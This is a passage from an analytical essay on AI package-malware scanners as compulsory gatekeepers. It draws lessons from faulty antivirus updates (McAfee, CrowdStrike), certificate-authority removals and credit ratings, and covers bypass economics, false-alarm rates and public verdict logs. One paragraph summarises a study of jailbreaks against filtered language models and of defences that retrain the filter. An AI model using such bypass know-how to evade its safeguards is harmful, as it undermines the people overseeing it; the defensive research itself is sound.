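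This problem differs from accidental shared errors. Two scanners that rarely miss the same ordinary malware might still be vulnerable to the same deliberate attack, so a registry choosing a second vendor would need to test for both problems.

### The race between bypass and repair

A strong counterargument is that a single vendor sees attacks on everyone in the ecosystem, so it can notice a new bypass sooner than a vendor with a quarter of the customers. It can then fix the weakness for everyone at once. The harm from a bypass depends on how many people the attacker reaches before the vendor fixes it.

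Suppose the attack in the example reaches 5,000 developers a day and that a vendor notices it after 2,000 of its users have become victims. With four vendors, each bypass reaches 1,250 developers a day:

| | One vendor | Each of four vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | about 10 hours | about 38 hours |
| Victims if the repair then takes 3 days | 17,000 | 5,750 |
| Victims if the repair then takes 7 days | 37,000 | 10,750 |

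At $2 per victim, the attacker needs 25,000 victims to recover the $50,000. With a single vendor, the attack breaks even if the repair takes 4.6 days, so it is unprofitable against a three-day repair but profitable against a seven-day one. With four vendors, the attack would be unprofitable at either speed, because each bypass reaches too few people.

But an attacker who does not need to make a profit, such as a government, could pay for all four bypasses. That attacker would reach 4 × 5,750 = 23,000 victims with a three-day repair, compared with 17,000 under the single vendor. The total is higher because each of the four vendors has to discover the attack for itself. If they shared samples of new malware, as legitimate scanning services do, they could remove much of the single vendor's advantage.

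Experiments suggest that repairs can be quick once a defender has an example of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules) on three models protected by a filter. In the most successful repair method, another model wrote imitations of the jailbreaks already seen, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. After the defenders had seen one example of each kind, similar attacks succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions less than 1/15 as often. The retrained filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests.

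However, Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. A scanner's vendor may not know that malware has got through. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service, which stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. A three-day repair would have made little difference in that case, because nobody noticed the attack for more than three years.

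Antivirus vendors have often responded quickly once they knew of an attack. After researchers published a bypass for a machine-learning antivirus product in 2019, its vendor automatically deployed a patch within three days. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), however, CERT Coordination Center doubted that the patch would stop all similar bypasses.

Apple has responded quickly to some Mac security threats and slowly to others. In 2011 it updated its built-in malware check to recognise the Mac Defender malware, and a variant that evaded the update appeared within hours, according to MacRumors' *New Variant of 'Mac Defender' Quickly Evades Apple's Security Update* (2011). MacRumors' *Apple and Mac Defender Malware Authors Continue Cat and Mouse Game* (2011) reports that Apple added detection for a new variant within a day. But Apple fixed the Java flaw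 behind Flashback about two months after Oracle had fixed it for Windows and other systems, according to Burt's *Apple iOS Needs Antivirus Protection* (2012). Mac users who relied on Apple for the fix were exposed until then.

Repairing the scanner also doesn't remove the malicious packages it has already let into the registry, so the vendor has to scan the registry again. The detection system in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* took an average of 34 seconds per package. At that speed, checking one version of each of PyPI's roughly 640,000 packages would take about 250 days on one machine, or two and a half days on 100. A rescan would still come too late for many victims, because 94.4% of the malicious packages in that study attacked during installation.

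A registry can gain time by suspending all new uploads. *CHASE* reports that PyPI did this temporarily in March 2024 after attackers flooded it with malware named to resemble popular packages. Companies can also delay installing new versions. GitHub's package firewall lets customers set the length of the delay, according to Zorz's interview with a GitHub manager. Before npm began scanning packages ahead of publication, malicious ones stayed available for between six minutes and six weeks, according to OpenSourceMalware. A delay of a few days would have protected users from the packages npm removed soonest, but not from those that stayed up for weeks.

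Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. If every company waited a week, there would be fewer early victims to raise the alarm, and discovery would depend more on researchers who examine new packages. The researchers found the 219 malicious packages on PyPI with their own scanner, checked them by hand and reported them, and PyPI removed them all. An independent scanner can therefore speed up discovery even if it can't block anything, as long as it doesn't share the weakness the attacker is using.

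## Faulty updates and false alarms: lessons from antivirus

An update system that lets a vendor repair every customer's scanner at once can also spread a fault to all of them. Antivirus companies send out updates constantly because new malware keeps appearing. Updates from McAfee in 2010 and CrowdStrike in 2024 disabled large numbers of computers with no attacker involved. McAfee's software flagged a harmless file as malware, while CrowdStrike's crashed before it could classify anything.

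### McAfee, April 2010

McAfee's software recognised malware partly by comparing files with a list of definitions, called a DAT file. The company released DAT 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2010). McAfee intended the update to catch Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files. But the software also mistook a legitimate program, svchost.exe, for the virus. Windows needs this program for networking and other services. On affected machines, McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the computers lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

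McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). In 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a customer who had attended a talk by a McAfee engineer reported that another engineer had altered the test setup to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had restored it. The tests therefore missed the conflict with Windows XP Service Pack 3. Even on that version, the fault apparently affected only machines where a scan setting, off by default, had been turned on, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010).

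Many companies used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that this tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster. The tool could not undo the damage because the affected machines were offline. McAfee removed the file from its corporate download servers within five hours, but the engineer at the talk conceded that the company had no quick way to withdraw an update once other servers had copied it.

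Technicians usually had to repair each machine in person. They started Windows in its restricted safe mode, copied in a correction and, if necessary, replaced svchost.exe. One of Bruneau's readers reported that the update had affected almost all of a company's 600 users. Another praised testing each update on a group of machines first.

McAfee said the fault affected less than 0.5% of its business customers but would not say how many machines were affected. Outside guesses went as high as 300,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. That is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. At 30 minutes per machine, an estimate from the head of a computer forensics company, the repairs would have taken up to 150,000 hours.

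McAfee bore little of this cost. It offered to reimburse home users' reasonable repair expenses and gave business customers a year's subscription to an automated check of their systems. It estimated its loss at 1 to 2 cents per share, out of expected adjusted earnings of 58 to 62 cents for the quarter (finanzen.at, 2010).

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, uses a sensor on each customer's computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can usually close an ordinary program that crashes and keep running, but an unhandled error in the kernel stops the whole machine.

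At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a new version of a settings file, Channel File 291. The file contained rules for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on a computer use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash through these steps:

1. In February, CrowdStrike had added a new type of rule to the sensor. The rule's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
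2. The rules that CrowdStrike used in testing, and the first ones it sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never needed the missing input.
3. One of the two rules sent on 19 July required a particular value in that field.
4. A validation program checked the rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and approved them.
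5. The sensor tried to read the 21st input. It lacked a check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the July rules because four earlier rules of this type had worked and because it trusted its validation program. Loading the file on a few ordinary Windows computers first would probably have exposed the fault.

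CrowdStrike was sending out 10 to 12 settings files a day, each to all customers at once, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor's code, but they could not delay the settings files. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

The widely quoted figure of 8.5 million crashed machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, is an estimate from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike gave Congress no count of its own in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), but its customer list, which included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states, helps explain the disruption. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Garbarino Request Public Testimony From CrowdStrike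 CEO* (2024) lists effects on aviation, healthcare, banking, media and emergency services.

Some machines recovered after restarting and downloading the corrected file. On others, somebody had to delete the bad file by hand, and encrypted computers could also require a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 24 July the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the number online the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July may have been well above 3%.

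Most Windows computers were unaffected because they did not run Falcon. If a law had required Falcon on all of them, the same mistake would have put more than a hundred times as many machines at risk.

### How one vendor's error reached others

Using several vendors offers less protection if they copy one another's verdicts. Around the beginning of 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether vendors were doing this. According to its analyst Magnus Kalkuhl, the company created 20 harmless files and marked ten of them as malicious in its own product. It then submitted the files to VirusTotal, a website that checks each file with many antivirus products and shares the results with their makers. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the ten marked files.

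The experiment was small, and Kaspersky had an interest in showing that rivals copied its work. Kaspersky also acknowledged that some products may have flagged the files because of their own oversensitive rules. But a customer who saw 15 vendors agree would have had good reason to believe the files were dangerous, even though much of the agreement came from one invented verdict.

AI scanners trained on other scanners' verdicts could copy errors in the same way. Those errors may be hard to remove, because models already trained on a false alarm will not automatically change when the original vendor withdraws it.

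### Fail open or fail closed

A bad update, an ordinary outage or an order to withdraw a model can leave a gatekeeper with no verdicts on the code it screens. It then either fails open and lets code through unchecked, or fails closed and blocks all code until checking resumes.

At 30,000 packages a day, npm would receive about 1,600 during an outage as long as CrowdStrike's 78 minutes. If 1% of them were malicious, failing open would let in about 16 malicious packages. Failing closed would keep those out but delay nearly 1,600 legitimate ones, perhaps including urgent security fixes.

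Attackers can exploit either rule by overloading the scanner. This lets malware through if the registry fails open and stops everyone from publishing if it fails closed. Exempting well-known packages from the wait would be risky, because attackers often publish malware through accounts stolen from trusted maintainers. A backup scanner from another vendor would be safer. Even if it missed 10% of malware, it would let through only one or two of the 16 malicious packages.

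Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on what stops when it fails closed. Hospital staff cannot use a computer that has crashed, but a registry can usually hold new releases for an hour while developers keep using the old ones. CrowdStrike's faulty file was meant to gather information about possible new attacks, so most customers would have lost very little by running without it for an hour. Registries therefore have a stronger case for failing closed, although that case weakens if an outage lasts for days and delays many security fixes.

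### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Scanners can cause widespread disruption even when they work as designed. In a post quoted by OpenSourceMalware, GitHub warned that a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate npm releases a day. GitHub also said in the post that hundreds of new packages contained malicious code each day.

Suppose 300 of the day's 30,000 packages are malicious, and a scanner catches 98% of those while flagging 1% of the good ones. It flags 300 × 0.98 = 294 malicious packages and 29,700 × 0.01 = 297 good ones. About half of its alarms are false, even though it judges about 99% of all packages correctly. This happens because good packages far outnumber malicious ones.

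More generally, let b be the share of packages that are malicious (the base rate), m the scanner's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is:

b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The base rate on npm is uncertain. OpenSourceMalware also cites a figure from the security company Sonatype of around 46 malicious packages a day earlier in 2026. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters for a scanner that misses 2% of malware.

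| False-alarm rate | Good packages flagged per day | Correct alarms, with 300 malicious packages a day | Correct alarms, with 46 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.1% | about 30 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.01% | about 3 | 99% | 94% |

Human review before blocking can remove many false alarms. With 300 malicious packages a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, people would have to review 591 packages a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 99 hours, or a day's work for 12 or 13 people. If the reviewers were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the number of good packages blocked would fall from 297 to about 15. They would also release about 15 malicious packages that the scanner had caught.

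Attackers can overwhelm a team of human reviewers. In 2025 a campaign called IndonesianFoods put more than 150,000 malicious packages on npm in a couple of days. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have taken more than 25,000 hours, so reviewers would have had to group near-identical packages and judge them together.

### Legitimate tools that look like malware

False alarms affect some software developers more than others. A penetration tester and a criminal may use the same code to take control of a computer remotely. Even a better model cannot always distinguish the two uses, because the code does not show whether the computer's owner gave permission.

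npm's requirement that authors declare dual-use packages supplies some of this missing information. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will make such a declaration, so the work falls on honest security researchers. Authors cannot look up whether GitHub considers their package dual-use, and one who misses GitHub's email may discover it only when npm blocks a release.

The claim about attackers is too strong, since some would make a declaration if it got them more lenient treatment. GitHub's extra scans for declared packages make this less attractive. The complaint about unclear rules is more persuasive. For example, researchers demonstrate an attack called dependency confusion by publishing a package under the same name as a company's internal one, so that the company's computers install it by mistake. GitHub has not said whether its dual-use rules cover these demonstrations. It has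 faced this problem itself, when a package that targeted its own repositories in November 2025 turned out to be a security exercise.

### When the vendor changes the model

If a vendor replaces the model behind a scanner, verdicts can change for every user at once, as they do after an antivirus update. A package that passed on Monday might fail on Tuesday with no change to its code. If the vendor does not announce the new model, the package's author and the registry may not know why.

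A faulty model update should be easier to reverse than the faulty updates from McAfee and CrowdStrike were. When a model runs on the vendor's servers, a bad version leaves no broken files on customers' computers. If the vendor has kept the old version running, it can switch back, and the registry can then rescan the packages it blocked.

A fault may be much harder to find in a new model than in an antivirus update. An engineer can list the definitions added to an antivirus update, but no such list exists for a new model. Training the model to recognise one kind of malware may change its verdicts on unrelated code. A language model's verdicts also vary between runs, so testers have to run the old and new versions several times to tell a real change from chance.

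A staged rollout, in which a small group receives an update first, works best when failures are obvious. CrowdStrike would have seen crashes within minutes. But if a registry tried a new model on 1% of its packages, or 300 a day, and the new model's false-alarm rate was 0.1% instead of the old model's 0.01%, it would wrongly block only one package every three days or so, too few to reveal the problem quickly. Once the model checked every package, it would wrongly block about 30 a day.

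The registry could instead run both models on every package but act only on the old one's results. In this example, the new model would raise about 27 extra false alarms a day, and reviewers could find them by checking the packages on which the models disagreed. Running both would roughly double the cost of scanning during the trial and would not reveal malware that both versions missed.

### Who receives an update first

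After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its settings files in stages. It tests each file internally, then sends it to customers who volunteered to receive it early, and then to the rest. Customers can also delay or decline an update. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to a random 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

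Mark Green, who chaired the House committee, thought that ending simultaneous updates would have prevented the outage. He was probably right, because CrowdStrike's own Windows computers would have crashed first. McAfee's fault was harder to catch this way, since it required a particular version of Windows and an unusual setting. The first group to receive an update has to include unusual machines as well as common ones. McAfee planned to let customers submit copies of their standard setups for testing.

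A customer who delays an update also goes without its protection. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a Falcon sensor with paused updates becomes less effective over time. After a later faulty McAfee update, a reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that an 18-hour delay and a group of test machines had protected their company. McAfee's advice in 2010, as summarised by 404 Tech Support, included "Delay DAT release and let somebody else suffer". 404 Tech Support asked what would happen if everybody did that. Staged rollout avoids this problem by setting in advance who receives the update first.

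If a code scanner were compulsory, the registry would decide when to switch to a new model version, and package authors would have to accept its choice. The registry could require its vendor to announce new versions and keep the old one available for several weeks. But if the vendor had changed the model to stop a bypass, attackers could keep using that bypass at every registry that had not switched.

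Outside rules can reduce reliance on a vendor's promise to release updates carefully. SecurityWeek reported that, by June 2025, Microsoft required security companies in its antivirus partnership programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

### Moving antivirus out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft has also worked to limit the damage a faulty security product can do. In June 2025 it announced a private preview of a platform that lets such products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. RCPmag's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) lists CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne and Sophos among the partners. Microsoft's *What's next*, dated 17 November 2026, reports that the platform is generally available on Windows 11.

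*Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* ("Microsoft closes the Windows kernel to antivirus products"; Maldonado, 2026) reports dates for ESET, Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender. Microsoft, however, describes the change as reducing reliance on kernel components. CrowdStrike argued in 2024 that a robust product still needed the kernel for some functions, such as watching for malware that starts before ordinary programs can run.

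If a security product runs outside the kernel, an error like CrowdStrike's should crash the product and leave Windows running. The computer would then fail open, working but less protected until the product restarted. Moving products out of the kernel would not prevent an error like McAfee's, because any product that can quarantine files may remove one that Windows needs. It also makes competing products depend on the same Microsoft platform, where a single fault could affect them all.

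A registry can limit the damage from false alarms by restricting what its scanner may do automatically. If the scanner can only hold new releases, a false alarm leaves users with the previous version. If it can also remove packages that people already use, a false alarm on a popular one could stop thousands of projects from building, much as the loss of svchost.exe disabled Windows.

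## Removing a failed gatekeeper: lessons from certificate authorities

A vendor can correct a bad update, but some failures are so serious that the gatekeeper has to be removed. Somebody else must then take over its work, and its past approvals become doubtful. Browser makers have faced this several times, when they stopped trusting a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites.

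### What a certificate authority does

When people open their bank's website, an attacker on the same network could try to send them a convincing copy instead. The browser therefore requests a certificate from the site, a file that links the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser warns visitors not to continue unless an authority it trusts has signed the certificate, so certificates are effectively compulsory for any site that wants visitors.

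Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), Google, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust, called a root store, and run a root programme that sets the rules for joining the list and staying on it. Roughly a hundred organisations are trusted by every major browser, according to MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. An authority's root certificate, the one on the list, usually signs intermediate certificates, which then sign the certificates of websites.

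Software vendors' lists of trusted certificate authorities can differ. In 2014, an Indian government body issued false certificates for several Google domains. Most programs on Windows trusted them because Microsoft's list included the Indian root, but Firefox did not, as The Register (2014) reported.

### Two small authorities: DigiNotar and eMudhra

In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it issued more than 500 false certificates for major websites and intelligence services such as the CIA and MI6. A false certificate for Google became widely known on 29 August, when van Brouwershaven (2011) asked about it on Mozilla's public mailing list.

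Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list that week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* explains that DigiNotar had found and revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. The extent of the breach was also still unknown.

DigiNotar also supplied certificates for Dutch government websites. The government's security team judged that the attackers had not compromised these, and Mozilla agreed to exempt them, according to a Mozilla statement quoted on Launchpad. Within days, the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption, The Register (2011) reported. The interior minister told citizens not to log in to government sites until they had certificates from other suppliers, according to Computerwoche.

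Removing the root was not enough, because a browser could still accept one of DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had also signed it. On 6 September, Mozilla (2011) therefore explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates.

The Indian authority eMudhra failed without a break-in. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight of its intermediate certificates. A private key is a secret number, d, and the matching public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve. The multiplication follows special rules that make it impractical to work backwards to d, provided d is a huge random number. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that all eight keys were below 256, and one was 4. He recovered them on a laptop in less than a second by trying every possibility.

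Six of the keys could sign certificates for websites and two could sign software. eMudhra had created them in April 2025, and the error went undetected in two independent audits, according to Greig (2026) in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Mozilla's Jackson in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google blocked them in Chrome the same day, followed by Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business.

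Chrome's managers treated another eMudhra root, which had no known weak keys, more gently. They asked the company how it created and handled keys and found the answers inadequate. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) then announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued under that root after 16 November but continue to accept earlier ones. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust.

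### Two large ones: Symantec and Entrust

In March 2017, Google proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec, then among the largest certificate authorities, because Symantec had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, about 19 months after the proposal. In the meantime, another authority, DigiCert, bought Symantec's certificate business and issued replacements.

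In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would later that year stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing the company's repeated rule breaches and unkept promises to improve. Chrome kept trusting existing certificates until they expired, so customers only had to buy their next one elsewhere.

### Let's Encrypt's missed deadline

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically. Its error in 2020 was a failure to check some CAA records, which domain owners can use to name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domains. An authority must check these records no more than eight hours before it issues a certificate. If a request covered ten domains that needed a fresh check, for example, Let's Encrypt's software checked one of them ten times and skipped the other nine.

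According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), staff confirmed the bug at 03:08 UTC on 29 February, stopped issuing certificates two minutes later and had a fix in place by 05:22. The bug had probably existed since July 2019. It affected 3,048,289 valid certificates, or 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's roughly 116 million active certificates, as SecurityWeek reported. Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them all by 03:00 UTC on 5 March.

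Let's Encrypt asked Mozilla for an exemption in *Let's Encrypt*, a thread jaas opened on a public bug tracker. It argued that real harm was very unlikely, because the domain's owner would have had to forbid Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates after somebody obtained one and before the same person asked for another. Mozilla replied that it never granted exceptions, but its guidance let each authority decide whether obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it.

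By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56% of those affected by the error. These included 445 that it treated as most urgent because, when it found the error, the domains' records forbade it to issue them. It left the other 1,336,893 in place, and according to its scans, websites were still using most of them.

Besides broken websites, the authority feared that visitors who saw a warning about a revoked certificate might search for a way around it. The top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to turn the check off, and few people who did so would turn it back on. Enforcing the rule in this case could therefore have weakened protection against truly dangerous certificates.

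| Date in 2020 | Affected certificates neither revoked nor expired |
|---|---|
| 5 March (deadline) | 1,336,893 |
| 7 March | 1,003,596 |
| 27 March | 685,234 |
| 27 April | 327,352 |
| 4 May | 124,940 |
| 29 May | 0 |

The number was certain to reach zero within three months because Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days. To avoid missing another deadline, Let's Encrypt promised to develop a way to notify its customers' computers of a coming revocation, so that the computers could replace their certificates automatically.

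### Whether size bought leniency or time

Symantec's size gave its customers more time but did not save its business. Let's Encrypt did receive some leniency. When it missed a fixed deadline for revoking more than a million certificates, it had to report its progress and have the lapse listed in its next audit. Mozilla explicitly recognises in its guidance that revoking a very large number of certificates could harm the web, an argument that a small authority could seldom make.

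However, the cases differ in more than size. Let's Encrypt disclosed a low-risk mistake within hours, whereas DigiNotar had kept quiet about a break-in. eMudhra was small, yet Chrome phased out trust in its other root gradually, as it did for Entrust. Browser makers seem to act within days when attackers can forge certificates at will, and more slowly when existing certificates are probably sound. No authority as large as Let's Encrypt has yet failed as badly as DigiNotar. If one did, browser makers would have to choose between trusting forged certificates and cutting visitors off from a large part of the web.

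A cut-off date would be less useful to a registry that removed a failed AI scanner. The date protects people if the scanner has recently become worse. But if the model never recognised a certain kind of malware, its approvals from last year are as doubtful as today's. Those approvals also never expire, so people can still install a package the scanner approved three years ago.

A registry could apply the 90-day limit to its approvals, so that they lapse unless a scanner renews them. One machine would need about 250 days to check every current package on PyPI, so four checks a year would occupy about three machines. Covering every old version would take much more machine time. If the registry changed vendors, the new scanner would check every current package within three months, without an emergency rescan.

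Removal also requires a substitute. A website whose certificate authority is removed can get a certificate from one of many others, often on the same day. A registry that has only ever used one vendor's model would first have to find and test another. The vendor would know this, so the registry's threat to leave would be less credible.

### Many authorities and many weak points

Website certificates earned eMudhra only 1% of its revenue, but Jackson (2026) explains in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* that anyone with one of the weak keys for websites could have impersonated any site, including sites whose owners had never dealt with the company. A browser normally accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so each authority added gives attackers another chance. Having about a hundred authorities made it possible to replace a bad one, but it did not protect anybody before the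 bad one was replaced.

Authorities also vouch for one another. In May 2025, Sectigo signed all eight of eMudhra's weak intermediates with one of its old roots. Software that trusted Sectigo's root therefore accepted certificates signed with eMudhra's weak keys, even if it had never trusted eMudhra. A registry that dropped one scanner vendor could have the same problem if another vendor on its list resold that vendor's model or copied its verdicts.

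CAA records are meant to restrict this power, but they rely on the authority to check them correctly, and Let's Encrypt failed to do so. A forger with a stolen key can ignore them. Browser makers can impose firmer limits. Bitdefender reported that after the false Google certificates of 2014, Google planned to accept the Indian root only for certain Indian domains, such as gov.in. A registry could similarly approve a scanner for a single programming language, so that the scanner's mistakes would not affect packages in other languages.

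### Browser makers as a second gatekeeper

A website needs only one certificate authority, but nearly all the major browsers must trust that authority, because few site owners would pay for a certificate that failed in Chrome or on iPhones. Each of the four main root programmes can therefore ruin an authority's business, and this concentration of power makes discipline possible. In 2015, for example, Google dropped the Chinese authority CNNIC from all its products because CNNIC had handed its powers to an organisation unfit to hold them (Google, 2015).

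The root programmes can remove a certificate authority without showing that anyone suffered harm. Chrome's decision on the second eMudhra root rested on the company's failure to prove that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. A registry could apply the same standard to a scanner vendor that refused to explain a serious miss.

These private decisions can affect governments. Mozilla's block left Dutch ministries looking for new certificates, and India's technology ministry publicly defended eMudhra while it investigated. This power has some checks. Mozilla discusses cases on a public mailing list, and companies can tell Chrome to keep trusting a root on their own machines.

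Browser makers also control less software than their influence suggests. Helme points out that package managers, programming tools and automated scripts usually rely on a list of authorities stored on the computer and do not check whether a certificate has been revoked. When Jackson listed software updates on 20 October, fixes were ready for Go and a widely used Python package but still pending for Node.js, which runs npm's command-line tool. Apple had already blocked the weak certificates on Macs, but the built-in download tool curl used a separate list that Apple had not updated.

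The weak certificates had expiry dates in 2040, so old devices could keep accepting them for years. A package registry would face a similar problem. If a scanner failed, the registry could withdraw its approvals, but companies that had already copied the packages to their own servers would have to find and remove those copies.

A registry is well placed to oversee scanner vendors as browser makers oversee certificate authorities, by admitting several under published rules and removing any that break them. The registry and the vendors would have to be separate organisations. If GitHub, which owns npm, built npm's scanner itself, no other organisation could remove it as the vendor.

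### Certificate Transparency

The public learned of DigiNotar's false Google certificate partly by luck. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, now makes such discoveries much more likely. It works in four steps:

1. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority submits it to several logs that anyone can read.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate.
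3. The website shows these timestamps to the browser, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject certificates without them.
4. Domain owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that the owners never requested.

The logs are append-only, and their mathematical structure lets outsiders detect an operator that deletes or alters an old entry. The logs' timestamps also make cut-off dates enforceable, because an authority cannot avoid one by writing an earlier date on its certificates. Chrome used these timestamps to enforce its cut-off date for eMudhra.

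The best reassurance about eMudhra's weak keys came from the logs, which contained no website certificates issued with those keys. Chrome requires certificates to be logged by default, so it would not have accepted a forgery. Unlogged forgeries could still have been used against software that doesn't require logging. The weak public keys were visible for about 18 months before anyone discovered the problem, because they looked valid and passed every routine check, and finding it required someone to think of trying tiny numbers.

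### A public log of a model's verdicts

A registry could keep a similar log of its scanner's verdicts. Each entry might contain:

- the package's name, version and hash;
- the time of the scan and the exact version of the model;
- the verdict, and whether a person had reviewed it;
- any later appeal or correction.

Outsiders could then see whether a vendor had quietly changed its model, treated identical packages differently or altered a verdict after an attack. If the registry used two scanners and logged both, researchers could also estimate how often both missed the same malware. Whenever a malicious package was discovered, they could check the log to see whether one scanner or both had passed it. The estimate would leave out undiscovered malware, which may be what both scanners are most likely to miss.

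A log of malware verdicts on public packages would reveal few secrets, since the packages are already public or about to be. It should still leave out the scanner's detailed scores and reasons, which would help attackers adjust their malware until it passed.

Vulnerabilities need much more secrecy than certificates. If a public log recorded a severe flaw in a popular library, attackers would know where to look even if the entry left out the details. Maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported by November 2026, so a public log would have exposed more than 4,000 unpatched flaws. Companies would also object to entries about their private code.

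The vendor could partly solve this by publishing only a hash of its report combined with a long random number. Nobody could read the report from the hash. After the maintainers had fixed the flaw, the vendor would release the report and the number, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the vendor had not changed the report. Clean scans would need entries of the same form, because otherwise the presence of an entry would reveal that a flaw existed. The vendor would also need a deadline for opening each entry, or it could hide embarrassing ones forever.

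### Proving a wrong certificate and proving a miss

A wrong certificate is itself strong evidence. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognise a false one immediately. The certificate also carries the authority's signature, so the authority cannot plausibly deny that its key signed it. The researcher who reported eMudhra's weak keys gave equally simple proof by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key, and anyone could verify the signatures with free software.

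It is much harder to prove that a model missed a harmful package. Someone first has to discover that the approved package is harmful, and its author may insist that it is a legitimate security tool. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the scan, in which case nobody can reproduce the verdict. No one can spot the error just by reading a log, as a domain owner can with a certificate. Package authors come closest, because they know what their packages are for, but they will complain about false alarms, not misses.

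Even a proven miss does not show that the vendor did anything wrong, because every scanner misses some malware. A certificate authority, by contrast, should never issue a certificate to an impostor. At 300 malicious packages a day, a scanner with a promised 2% miss rate would pass about six of them daily. A browser maker can therefore act on one forged certificate, but a registry has to measure a scanner's miss rate before dismissing its vendor for missing malware.

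The registry could measure the scanner's miss rate by adding known malware to its queue without releasing it to users. With 100 test packages, a scanner with a 2% miss rate would miss about two and one with a 4% miss rate about four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000, they would miss about 20 and 40, with standard deviations of about 4 and 6, so the registry could usually tell them apart. The vendor must not be able to recognise the test packages, and the registry has to keep adding new kinds of malware, or the vendor could pass the test by learning its contents.

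## When rules require a private judgement: lessons from credit ratings

A scanner's vendor has less reason to reduce its miss rate if a law or contract obliges people to buy its verdicts. American financial rules put credit rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, in a similar position. Their ratings of mortgage securities failed badly in 2007 and 2008, yet the largest agencies remained dominant and very profitable.

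### What a credit rating is

Companies and governments borrow from many investors at once by issuing bonds, which promise interest and repayment on a fixed date. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to keep that promise. The issuer usually pays for the rating. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use letter grades, from AAA for the safest bonds down through AA, A and BBB. These four grades count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Moody's uses slightly different letters.

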